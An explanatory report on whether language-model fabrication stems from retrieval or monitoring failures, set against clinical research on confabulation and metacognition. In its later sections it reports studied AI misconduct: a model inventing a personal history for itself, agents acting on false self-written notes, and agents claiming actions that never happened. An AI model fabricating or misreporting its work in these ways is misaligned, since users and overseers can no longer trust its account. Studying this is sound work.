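# Is language model fabrication a retrieval failure or a monitoring failure?

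## What it means to fabricate, and where an answer can go wrong

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes give false answers in the same fluent, assured prose. Most researchers call such an answer a hallucination. This report calls it a fabrication, meaning a confident statement by a model that nothing in its training, or in the text it has been given, supports. Clinicians have long studied something that looks similar, called confabulation, in which patients report false memories with no intention to deceive.

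*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces its study of how models store and recall facts by asking which famous band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. It was Oasis. This question will be the example throughout. Suppose a model answers The Stone Roses, another Manchester band. Four things could have gone wrong.

1. Training never put the fact into the model. This is a failure of encoding, the storing of a fact in a brain or in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
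2. The model stored the fact, but the question did not bring it out. The same model might correctly complete a sentence about the early days of Oasis and still miss when the question starts from the club. This is a failure of retrieval, also called recall.
3. A wrong name came up and no warning arose. This is a failure of monitoring, which means producing a signal about whether a retrieved answer is right, or whether an answer is available at all.
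4. A warning did arise, and the model named the band anyway. This is a failure of answer control, the use of the monitoring signal to decide whether to answer, hedge or decline.

A fabrication requires more than one of these failures. A model that lacks a fact, or cannot reach it, would still reply "I don't know" if monitoring and answer control both worked. So the right answer must be missing or out of reach, and monitoring or answer control must also fail to stop a wrong one. The question of whether fabrication is a retrieval failure or a monitoring failure is therefore about which of the two is more common in practice, and which one developers can repair.

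### How a model arrives at a name

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes training as teaching the program to rank tokens by how likely they are to follow a given sequence. To answer a question, the model ranks the candidates for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not always pick the top candidate, because some randomness makes the prose more varied.

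NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards body, treats false output as a natural result of this design, since a program that imitates the statistics of its training text will produce some true sentences and some false ones. This is correct, but the same procedure produces both "Oasis" and "The Stone Roses", so it cannot by itself explain why a model gives one answer and not the other.

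For that one has to look inside. Between the question and the next token, the text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token position and puts out an updated list. The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state, and in a large model it runs to thousands of numbers. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

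p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. Suppose that each band's name is a single token and that only two bands are possible, with a logit of 5 for The Stone Roses and 4 for Oasis. At T = 1 the model names The Stone Roses with probability 0.73 and Oasis with probability 0.27. Someone who asks ten times will probably see both answers, but someone who asks once sees a single confident sentence that would read the same if its probability had been 0.99. The probabilities are also an imperfect guide, because a low one may only mean that there are several good ways to begin the sentence.

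A model's hidden states might contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its text. Researchers look for them by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from hidden states. They ask the model thousands of questions, record a hidden state h for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Then they test the probe on new questions. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 80% of the time.

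A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use by steering, which means changing the hidden states during a run and observing how the output changes. They often do this by adding a multiple of some direction v, so that h becomes h + αv. If steering along a supposed "doubt" direction changes the answer from "The Stone Roses" to "I don't know" (an abstention), that direction has some causal role in the decision.

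### Monitoring and control

The split between the third and fourth failures comes from the psychology of metacognition, the study of how people judge and manage their own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide the mind into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of what the object level is doing. The meta-level receives information from the object level through monitoring, and starts, continues or stops its actions through control. They stress that the two processes are logically independent, and one of their diagrams shows a "spylike" mechanism that has full information about a system but no power over it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, adds the opposite case, a system that controls without monitoring. Such a system might follow a blanket policy of declining every question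 about nightclubs, including those it would have answered correctly.

In their account of recall, a person who hears a question first gets a feeling of knowing or not knowing the answer. This feeling comes faster than recall and determines whether the person starts a search at all. If the search turns up nothing, the person weighs what remains of the feeling against the effort of continuing and eventually gives up, which is an omission error. If the search turns up a candidate, the person gives it as the answer if their confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Giving a wrong candidate is a commission error, and fabrication is the machine counterpart. The feeling of knowing can itself attach to the wrong thing, as when some people retrieve Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

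There is reasonable evidence that these parts can change independently in people. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which marijuana raised the rate of commission errors without changing the probability of correct recall. They also cite their own work on Mount Everest, where high altitude lowered commission errors, again without changing correct recall. They read the marijuana result as a shift in the threshold for answering. A lower threshold might also be expected to produce a few more correct answers, so correct recall probably stayed the same because few low-confidence answers were right.

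Monitoring can also fail while producing consistent judgments. In Nelson and Narens's first experiments, people saw pairs of numbers and words once and then judged which ones they would later recognise. Their judgments were highly consistent from one occasion to the next but had almost no power to predict recognition. Nelson and Narens likened this to a fun-house mirror, and eventually concluded that the pairs had never registered well enough in long-term memory for anyone to monitor them. In a follow-up, the group with worse recall monitored better. People who saw each pair once and were tested immediately recalled 35%, and 63% of them made judgments that pointed in the right direction. People who studied until they had recalled each pair once, and were tested three weeks later, recalled only 25%, but 86% of them made judgments that pointed in the right direction. The groups were small (27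 or 28 people each) and differed in both study and delay, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Still, these results show why the stability of a confidence signal, in a person or a model, is weak evidence that the signal is useful.

Koriat (2000) defines monitoring as the "subjective assessment of one's own knowledge". For models, the word has to mean only a signal that tracks correctness, with no claim that anything experiences it. The experimental test carries over more easily. In a procedure that Koriat and Goldsmith devised in 1996, people answer every question and then choose whether to volunteer or withhold each answer, and the experimenter measures how well those choices track accuracy. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* adapts this procedure for language models. Researchers do not yet agree on where models fall short. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*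 (2026) places the fault in control, meaning how models act on the signal, while *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence signals help determine when a model abstains.

### Hallucination, confabulation or fabrication

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, such as a voice that nobody else can hear. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake them for real ones. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, agrees that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, report two further reasons people give for preferring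 that word, which are that it is more considerate of people with mental illness and that healthy people also confabulate a little whenever they reconstruct a memory. NIST adopted "confabulation" as the official name of the risk. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, would borrow more such terms, including "source amnesia" for cases where a model is asked for a citation and supplies a paper that does not exist.

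The objections are serious. Sui and colleagues concede that both words are anthropomorphizing terms borrowed from psychiatry. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also choose "confabulation". They say that language models resemble confabulating patients in their observable behaviour, because both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Pantsar and Fabry reject the borrowing altogether. They argue that a metaphor fails if the two domains are too unlike, if nobody can supply a workable mapping between them, or if the domain it borrows from is itself unclear. The last condition seems to be a problem for "confabulation", since clinicians have several competing theories of what causes it. The metaphor is also easy to take too far. Smith and colleagues go on to compare a language model to an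 unrestrained left hemisphere of the brain and its human overseers to the right hemisphere, which is far more than a false answer about Oasis could establish.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose the blunter word "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. The word rather prejudges the matter, because whether models carry and use a signal of their own correctness is an open empirical question. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review these proposals along with "AI mirage", which moves the illusion from the model to its user. They observe that every alternative brings its own metaphorical commitments.

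A more practical difficulty is that machine-learning papers use "confabulation" in incompatible ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. They would call the sotorasib error a semantic illusion instead, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know it was Noah.

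This report uses "confabulate" for patients and "fabricate" for models, and applies "confabulation" to models only when discussing a paper that does so. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions, suggests "fact fabrication" for much the same purpose. People who fabricate usually mean to, but the word implies no intent here. NIST notes that some commenters found "fabrication" as anthropomorphic as "hallucination".

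The definition excludes two kinds of answer. One is an error the model learned from its training data, such as the wrong band from a mistaken web page. De Boer and colleagues also distinguish this kind of error from fabrication. The other is a hedged answer, such as "I'm not sure, perhaps The Stone Roses", which gives the reader a reason to check. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error, though 23 of the 24 authors they surveyed thought researchers should distinguish it from expressed uncertainty.

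### Why the diagnosis matters

Calderon and colleagues point out that a score counting right and wrong answers does not distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it could not reach. These failures call for different repairs. If the Boardwalk fact is missing, rewording the question will produce Oasis only by luck, and the model needs more training text, more capacity, or a document containing the answer. If the fact is present but out of reach, the document will still work, but simpler measures may too, such as rephrasing the question or giving the model room to reason before answering. Because a document helps in both cases, its success is little evidence of which failure occurred. The repair for a monitoring failure also depends on where it happened. If no warning arose, developers need to create a better signal or add an outside check. If a warning arose but had no effect, they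 need to change the model's response to it, perhaps by rewarding abstention in training.

Kim and colleagues tested part of this. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and five settings for randomness, adding no hints. They then re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, and the methods for correcting errors worked far better on questions the model had answered correctly in at least one variant than on questions it had always missed. Another paraphrase could always produce a correct answer to one of the missed questions, so that group is an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. Counting a single correct answer as success is also lenient. The typical question that met this standard was answered correctly on only about one paraphrase in seven, so some of the successes may have been lucky guesses. Of the 91 papers in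 their audit, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, most of them without trying the question another way.

The two downstream failures are just as easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead to training that doesn't reduce the error rate. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and is then trained to withhold its 30 least confident answers. If its confidence signal has an AUROC of 1.0, the model withholds all 30 wrong answers. If the signal is no better than chance, the model withholds on average 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and 30% of the answers it still gives are wrong, as before.

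## Spontaneous and provoked confabulation in patients

Clinicians have sorted patients who report false memories into types for more than a century. Some patients give a false answer only when asked a question. Others try to leave the hospital for an appointment that does not exist. Anyone who compares language models to confabulating patients therefore has to specify which type they mean.

### From Bonhoeffer to Schnider

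In a 1901 book on heavy drinkers, the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer drew an early distinction between two kinds of confabulation. As Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, spontaneous confabulations have a dreamlike quality, while confabulations of embarrassment cover a lapse of memory. Bonhoeffer also called the second kind "momentary", because they arise when a situation calls for a comment.

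In 1972 Berlyne distinguished "momentary" from "fantastic" confabulation, keeping the older term "momentary". In his account, a momentary confabulation always answers a question, and its content is a real memory moved to the wrong time. In 1987, after studying patients with Alzheimer's disease and with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a lack of vitamin B1, often in heavy drinkers, Kopelman renamed momentary confabulations "provoked" and fantastic ones "spontaneous". He considered provoked confabulation a normal response to a faulty memory. He thought spontaneous confabulation required frontal-lobe damage on top of amnesia, and consisted of memories recalled incoherently and out of context.

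The new labels also changed the distinction, because "fantastic" describes what a patient says, while "spontaneous" describes how the patient came to say it. A patient may volunteer a dull, plausible story, or answer a direct question with a wild one. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality*, objected that later authors conflated these features, using "spontaneous" for grandiose, wide-ranging stories and assuming that these were a more severe form of provoked confabulation.

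Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, proposed four forms of confabulation in 2008, and his group tested this scheme in *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012).

Intrusions are wrong words that a patient adds when recalling a list. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 42-year-old woman with a brain injury from a car accident. She added 37 intrusions in one word-list test, where healthy people add about one. Most came from other tests, some of which she had taken days before. She never confabulated in conversation. Intrusions are more common after brain damage, wherever the lesion is.

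Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, usually in answer to a question. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage. He correctly said that he was married with four children, but he said he had been married for 4 months when it had been 30 years. When someone asked how he could have four children after 4 months, he said that they were adopted. Momentary confabulations occur in many diseases and are only weakly tied to the site of brain damage, although they are somewhat more frequent after damage to the lower front part of the brain.

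In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false ideas and are confused about where they are and what day it is. One morning, a 58-year-old woman in the 1996 study packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy, although her children were all adults. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) lists the most frequent causes as a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery (a small vessel at the base of the brain), head injury and encephalitis. Apart from patients with dementia or acute confusion, every patient with a well-defined lesion in the literature he reviewed had damage to the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets, or to regions directly connected with it.

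Fantastic confabulations are stories that could not be true. The 2012 study included a 34-year-old man whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest. He said that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden the day before to kill him, because he was a spy on a mission at the hospital. Clinicians have described fantastic confabulations in severe psychosis, dementia and acute confusion.

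### Evidence that the forms are separate

The 1996 study by Schnider and colleagues included 16 patients with severe amnesia. An examiner can never be sure of not having prompted a remark, so the researchers used Berlyne's test of spontaneity, which counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation. A patient who talked of giving a speech to parliament would not qualify unless he did something about it, such as packing a suitcase. Six patients qualified. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions.

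The six patients who confabulated spontaneously did not produce more intrusions than the other ten (P = 0.9), as they should have if spontaneous confabulation were just the severe form of provoked confabulation. The woman who packed her suitcase produced no intrusions, while the woman who produced 37 never acted on a false belief. This pattern, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a one-way difference would be, because if each problem can occur without the other, neither can be a milder version of the other.

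A picture test did separate the groups. Patients watched a run of 120 pictures and said of each one whether they had already seen it in that run. An hour later they did the test again with the same pictures, under instructions to forget the first run. A patient who can't tell an hour ago from just now will give more false alarms the second time. The score was

(false alarms₂ / hits₂) − (false alarms₁ / hits₁)

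so that a patient with 30 hits in each run, whose false alarms rose from 3 to 18, would score 0.5. All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy control.

By contrast, patients who produced more intrusions also recalled more correct words after a delay (a rank correlation of 0.76) and did better on a verbal fluency test (0.51). Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search a poor memory broadly and so retrieve more words, both right and wrong. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this could be a low threshold for answering. The pattern did not reappear in 2012, when the correlation between intrusions and delayed recall was only 0.09.

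Nahum and colleagues tested 29 amnesic patients, of whom ten were behaviourally spontaneous confabulators. They measured momentary confabulation separately, with a questionnaire about the patient's own life, general knowledge, and the current time and place. Intrusions again showed no clear link to the other forms of confabulation, as they did not correlate significantly with false answers on the questionnaire (r = 0.22, P = 0.39) or distinguish the patients who acted on their confabulations.

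The behaviourally spontaneous confabulators stood out on two tasks. On the picture test they averaged 0.52, against 0.18 for the other patients. In the second task, patients predicted which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face until the patient had made several correct choices, then moved to the other. The spontaneous confabulators still chose the old face after 74% of these moves, compared with 24% for the other patients. Together, this error rate and delayed recall classified 93% of patients correctly. That figure probably overstates the accuracy, because the researchers picked the two measures from a long list using the same patients. Still, the gap between the groups is large, and it fits Schnider's view that these patients have lost "reality filtering", a check on whether a memory belongs to the present.

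The line between momentary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is less clear. Patients who acted on their confabulations gave about twice as many false answers on the questionnaire (10 versus 5), but the difference was no longer significant when questions about time and place were excluded (4.3 versus 1.7, P = 0.11). Nahum and colleagues treat behaviourally spontaneous confabulation as a special case of momentary confabulation with its own cause. They found no single cause for momentary confabulation in general, though patients who were slow to switch between tasks produced more of it. They also conclude that the term "provoked confabulation" is of little use for identifying mechanisms, since authors have used it both for intrusions and for false answers in conversation.

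These results complicate the choice between retrieval and monitoring. Intrusions look more like a by-product of effortful retrieval, while behaviourally spontaneous confabulation looks more like a monitoring failure. Confabulation in general would therefore be weak evidence for either diagnosis in language models.

### Disputes about the classification

Gianfranco Dalla Barba, who devised the questionnaire used in 2012, thinks that many confabulations fit neither the provoked nor the spontaneous type. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) classify them by content instead. In their studies, most confabulations, provoked or not, were personal habits that the patient mistook for a specific event, and less than 5% were bizarre. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the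 hospital that day with a friend who needed admission, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too. The radiologist did not suspect that the story was a confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte also count more than 20 brain areas in which lesions have accompanied confabulation, and they report spontaneous cases without orbitofrontal damage.

Caetano and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of confabulators had prefrontal damage, but they note that such damage seems neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation. They also report the clinical observation that patients who confabulate on Dalla Barba's test battery tend to confabulate spontaneously as well, which counts against a sharp separation between provoked and spontaneous confabulation.

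*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes one exception to that tendency, a man with Alzheimer's disease who told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could see a lover. He then answered all 165 questions of the battery correctly, but he took it only once, more than two years after his first visit. His beliefs are also close to what a psychiatrist might call delusions, though Belli and colleagues preferred "confabulation", partly because he seemed worried rather than jealous.

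Some of the disagreement comes from the criterion. The 1996 study used acting on a false story as its criterion because that is easier to observe than volunteering one, but a patient could volunteer false stories without ever acting on them. Schnider's group has therefore given good evidence of a distinct disorder of acting on memories that no longer apply, but has shown less about unprompted speech.

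### The gap-filling hypothesis

The old name "confabulation of embarrassment" reflects the theory that patients notice a gap in their memory and invent something to cover it. The 1994 edition of the American diagnostic manual still referred to imaginary events that "fill gaps in memory". If patients have a general urge to fill such gaps, they should also answer questions that have no answer.

Mercer and colleagues tried a version of this test in 1977. They returned to questions that a patient had answered with "I don't know" and falsely told him that he had given an answer, which the examiner had forgotten to write down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to supply an answer.

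Schnider and colleagues asked patients 30 questions without pressing them to answer. Fifteen were about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Healthy controls answered 0.8 of the 15 on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not significant (P = 0.50). Of the five spontaneous confabulators who took the test, two answered none of the fake questions and two answered more than any control did. With only five such patients, the test could easily have missed a real tendency in some of them, so the safe conclusion is that a person can confabulate without any general urge to fill gaps.

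The 2012 study repeated the test, and 20 of 25 patients answered no fake questions. But patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers on the main questionnaire (r = 0.69), which Nahum and colleagues take as some support for gap-filling in momentary confabulation. Much of the correlation comes from the man with the helicopter story, who had the highest score on both tests. The published scores of the other 14 patients give a correlation of about 0.30.

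Dalla Barba's battery includes questions to which "I don't know" is the appropriate reply. False answers to these were so rare in a 2012 study that the researchers did not analyse them separately, and both patients in the report by Belli and colleagues got all 30 right. But *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, C, with a raised score for confabulation on such questions about personal events, much like an earlier patient of the same group.

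A motivational account is compatible with most of this evidence. Patients would gain little from knowing who Princess Lolita is, but might find great comfort in believing that they still have a job and a home to go to. Defenders of the account argue that confabulations make an uncomfortable state of illness seem better, and they point to the pleasant emotional tone of many confabulations. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, a study of 42 people, found that they confabulated most about their own lives. This fits the motivational account, but damage to autobiographical memory could also explain it. Unpleasant confabulations are harder for the account to explain. One man in the 2012 study believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

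Gap-filling might also happen without a motive. Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that the brain fills holes in memory automatically, as it fills in the blind spot in vision. Nahum and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish this account from the motivational ones.

### Confabulation without falsehood

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that falsehood is the wrong criterion for confabulation, though most definitions require it. For example, a hypochondriac might seem to remember, on little or no evidence, that he had thyroid cancer, and be right by luck because he did have it but no doctor ever found it. Similarly, a patient with no access to the facts of his own life might happen to state his age correctly. It would be odd to call these reports genuine memories just because they are true.

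One alternative is to define confabulation as ill-grounded memory, meaning a memory claim without adequate justification. Bernecker rejects this as well, because he thinks some genuine memories are unjustified and some confabulations are justified. His own criterion is that when someone genuinely remembers, what they now seem to remember depends causally, and in the right way, on what they took in earlier. If they had taken in something different, they would now remember something different. Confabulation lacks this dependence. The criterion is hard to apply in a clinic, where a doctor can compare a report with the facts but can't inspect its causal history. Clinical tests therefore count false answers and miss confabulations that happen to be true.

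Bernecker writes about human memory, so applying his argument to models is an interpretation. But it fits fabrication rather well, because a fabricated answer is also defined by its lack of support, whether or not it is true. A model that never learned who first played at the Boardwalk might still say "Oasis" because the name of a famous band is a likely continuation. A benchmark would mark that answer correct. The dependence that Bernecker describes is also easier to test in models. Researchers can change what a model learns or reads and see whether its answer changes, which is close to a direct test.

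### What carries over to models

Provoked confabulation has an obvious counterpart in language models, since people mostly use them by asking them things. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) examines prompts that refer to a nonexistent section and likens them to questioning a patient about a false memory. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder study models that fabricate facts about unknown entities. One could interpret this as the machine version of the Princess Lolita test, which most patients pass.

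Machine-learning researchers have also adopted the gap-filling hypothesis, with less scrutiny than clinicians gave it. Kim and colleagues describe confabulation as a way to bridge knowledge gaps and associate it with the absence of relevant memories. But some of the confabulating patients in the 1996 study, including some spontaneous confabulators, performed normally on tests of whether they had stored new information. Because confabulation can occur without an encoding failure, the word is a poor label for errors that come from one.

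The term "spontaneous" is harder to apply to language models because all their output follows some prompt. A blog post, *confabulating instead of hallucinating in chatgpt and generative ai errors* (2023), links spontaneous confabulation to non-directed speech, but even a model's rambling is a response to a prompt.

*The Character of Confabulation* applies Kopelman's two types to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 answers to trivia questions. It counts a wrong answer as spontaneous if it is confident, elaborate and coherent, and as provoked if it is brief. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question and its accuracy was 17%. By this measure, 29% of its answers were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time and its accuracy was 3%. The change from refusing to answering looks like a change in answer control.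 The labels are less convincing, because every error answered a direct question and was therefore provoked in the ordinary sense. Sorting the errors by confidence and elaboration also mixes spontaneity with severity, which Schnider objected to.

A better substitute may be an invented detail that nobody asked for. A model might correctly name Oasis and then add a made-up attendance figure for the gig. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) measured something similar, although treating it as a counterpart of spontaneous confabulation is an interpretation. When users described an experience of their own and asked for a reply in kind, a reasoning model invented a life story for itself on about 40% of turns, with lines such as "I used to volunteer on a youth crisis line". The rate was about zero in an earlier test where the conversations did not invite such sharing. The user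 had not requested the invented facts, but the conversation still prompted them, much as Bonhoeffer's "momentary" situations did.

Schnider's criterion suggests looking instead for fabrications that an agent (a model that takes actions through software) acts on. This too is an interpretation, but there is a fairly close example. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) analysed agents that write themselves a note after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next one. In 16 of the 50 simulated household tasks that needed at least one note, the agent mostly repeated its earlier notes, and none of the 121 notes for those tasks mentioned the right object. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator restated the correct task at the start of every attempt. Similarly, Schnider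 describes a young lawyer in hospital who searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her, and nothing about the hospital changed her mind.

The false notes hurt the agent's performance less than this suggests. When Dixit and colleagues erased the notes before each attempt, the agent quickly solved two of the 16 tasks but still failed the other 14. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and the somewhat newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time. Their measure of confabulation is also broad, since it includes notes that merely leave the object out.

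Agents can also act on something false without stating it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software tasks, has a category for agents that claim to have done things that do not appear in the log. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also includes actions without any such claim, such as clicking a button that does not exist. Nahum and colleagues mention rare patients who are disoriented and behave as if they were not in hospital, but who hardly speak and so never confabulate. A test that counts false statements would miss both these patients and an agent that clicks a nonexistent button.

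## Rival explanations of why patients confabulate

Most confabulations contain pieces of real memories. The woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy, for example, did have a little boy some thirty years earlier. A theory of confabulation therefore has to explain both why an unsuitable memory came up and why the patient did not reject it. The main theories disagree about which needs more explaining.

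### Amnesia plus executive failure

Early clinicians noticed that many amnesic patients never confabulate, so they looked for a second factor besides amnesia. Schnider (2003) lists some of their candidates, including suggestibility, poor judgement and a "disturbed balance between introversion and extroversion". The candidate that lasted is a failure of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, direct their attention and hold back unsuitable responses. On this view, amnesia leaves patients with poor or mixed-up memories, and the executive failure lets them state those memories without noticing that anything is wrong.

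Two studies that Schnider cites support this. One looked at patients with damage near the base of the frontal lobes after a ruptured aneurysm, and the other at an unselected group of people with brain damage. In both, patients with worse executive problems confabulated more. But neither study distinguished between forms of confabulation. A large lesion also tends to damage several abilities, so the correlation could arise even if executive problems don't cause confabulation.

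Schnider's group compared spontaneous confabulators with other, more closely matched patients whose amnesia was about as severe. Common executive tests did not distinguish the two groups, and executive scores did not reliably improve as patients stopped confabulating.

This is fairly good evidence that amnesia plus ordinary executive failure is not enough to cause spontaneous confabulation. It is weaker evidence against executive failure in general, because the term covers many abilities and the common tests measure only some of them. The executive account better explains false answers to questions, since in the study by Nahum and colleagues, patients who were slow to switch between tasks gave more of them. Its larger problem is that "executive failure" does not specify what a healthy person does with a doubtful memory that a confabulating patient fails to do.

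### Strategic retrieval

Some memories return without effort, as when a song brings back a particular party, but others take work to recall. In *Confabulation and the Control of Recollection* (1996), Burgess and Shallice modelled this effortful recall using detailed records of healthy volunteers remembering recent everyday events. In a simplified version of their model, a man asked what he did last Sunday does the following.

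1. He specifies a cue. He turns the question into a description of what he is looking for, such as "a Sunday, after we moved house, when it was raining".
2. He searches. The description activates memories that fit it, and one of them comes to mind.
3. He checks the result against the question and against other things he knows. If he remembers lunch with his sister but knows that she was abroad last week, he rejects the memory, revises the description and searches again.

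Healthy people make mistakes in this process too, and Burgess and Shallice discuss confabulating patients' errors as related to these ordinary ones. They argue that damage to different components would produce the different patterns clinicians see. If the description is too vague, the search may return a Sunday from ten years ago, and the man will report it as last week's if the checking also fails.

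Henry, the man who said he had been married for four months and had four adopted children, illustrates the last step. The children should have made him reject the claim of a four-month marriage, but he dealt with the conflict only when someone pointed it out. So he could reason about it, but nothing seems to have prompted him to look for it.

Moscovitch and Melo tested the strategic account in 1997 by giving amnesic patients cue words and asking them to describe either a personal event or a historical one. The confabulating patients produced false accounts of both kinds. This suggests a fault in some process that personal and historical memory share, and it counts against theories that limit confabulation to memories of the patient's own life.

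In 2006 Gilboa and colleagues gave a more detailed account of the checking step, dividing it into two parts. The first is a "feeling of rightness", a fast, intuitive sense that a retrieved memory fits what the person was looking for. The second is a slower, deliberate check, which people carry out when the feeling is weak or they have another reason for doubt. The feeling of rightness comes after a memory is retrieved, unlike Nelson and Narens's feeling of knowing, which comes before the search. If it attaches to the wrong memories, the patient has no reason to begin the slower check and will speak with full confidence. This would explain why confabulating patients seem so sure of themselves. A failure of deliberate checking alone would not explain it, because a person who merely checks carelessly might be expected to back down when challenged.

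*The strategic account allows for both retrieval failure and monitoring failure.* Specifying a cue and searching belong to retrieval, while the feeling of rightness and the deliberate check belong to monitoring. Supporters of the account differ in which they emphasise. Schnider describes a proposal by Schacter that patients fail at focusing, so their cue matches many stored experiences and activates the wrong one. Gilboa and colleagues put more weight on monitoring. An ordinary memory interview cannot be used to tell which process failed, since a false story could come from a poor cue, a poor check or both. To isolate monitoring, an experimenter has to supply the cue and leave the patient only the judgement.

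Schnider objected in 2003 that no existing proposal explained why these patients confuse the past with the present, or which criteria the brain would use to tell that a retrieved memory is true. The feeling of rightness is only a partial answer, because it gives the missing signal a name and an approximate timing but does not explain what makes a memory feel right.

### Reality filtering

Schnider's own theory covers only the patients who act on their confabulations. He proposes that everything a person sees or thinks activates associated memories, many of which have nothing to do with the present. Normally the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex suppresses these irrelevant memories before the person becomes aware of their content. When this "reality filter" fails, a memory of going to work feels like a reason to go to work now. The filter does not determine which memories are activated.

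One of Schnider's patients believed that he was in Bordeaux when he was in Berne. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" According to Schnider, the patient's brain had already treated the memory of Bordeaux as current by the time he could think about it, so the view came too late to correct the belief. Schnider makes a similar point about caring for such patients. The mother believes her grown son is still a baby, and it is easier to persuade her that he has already eaten than that he is over 30.

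The main evidence comes from the two-run picture test. In the first run, familiarity is enough, because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. In the second run, every picture looks familiar, so patients have to sense whether they saw it a moment ago or in the earlier run. Schnider and colleagues measure how much the ratio of false alarms to hits rises from the first run to the second, and they call this score temporal context confusion.

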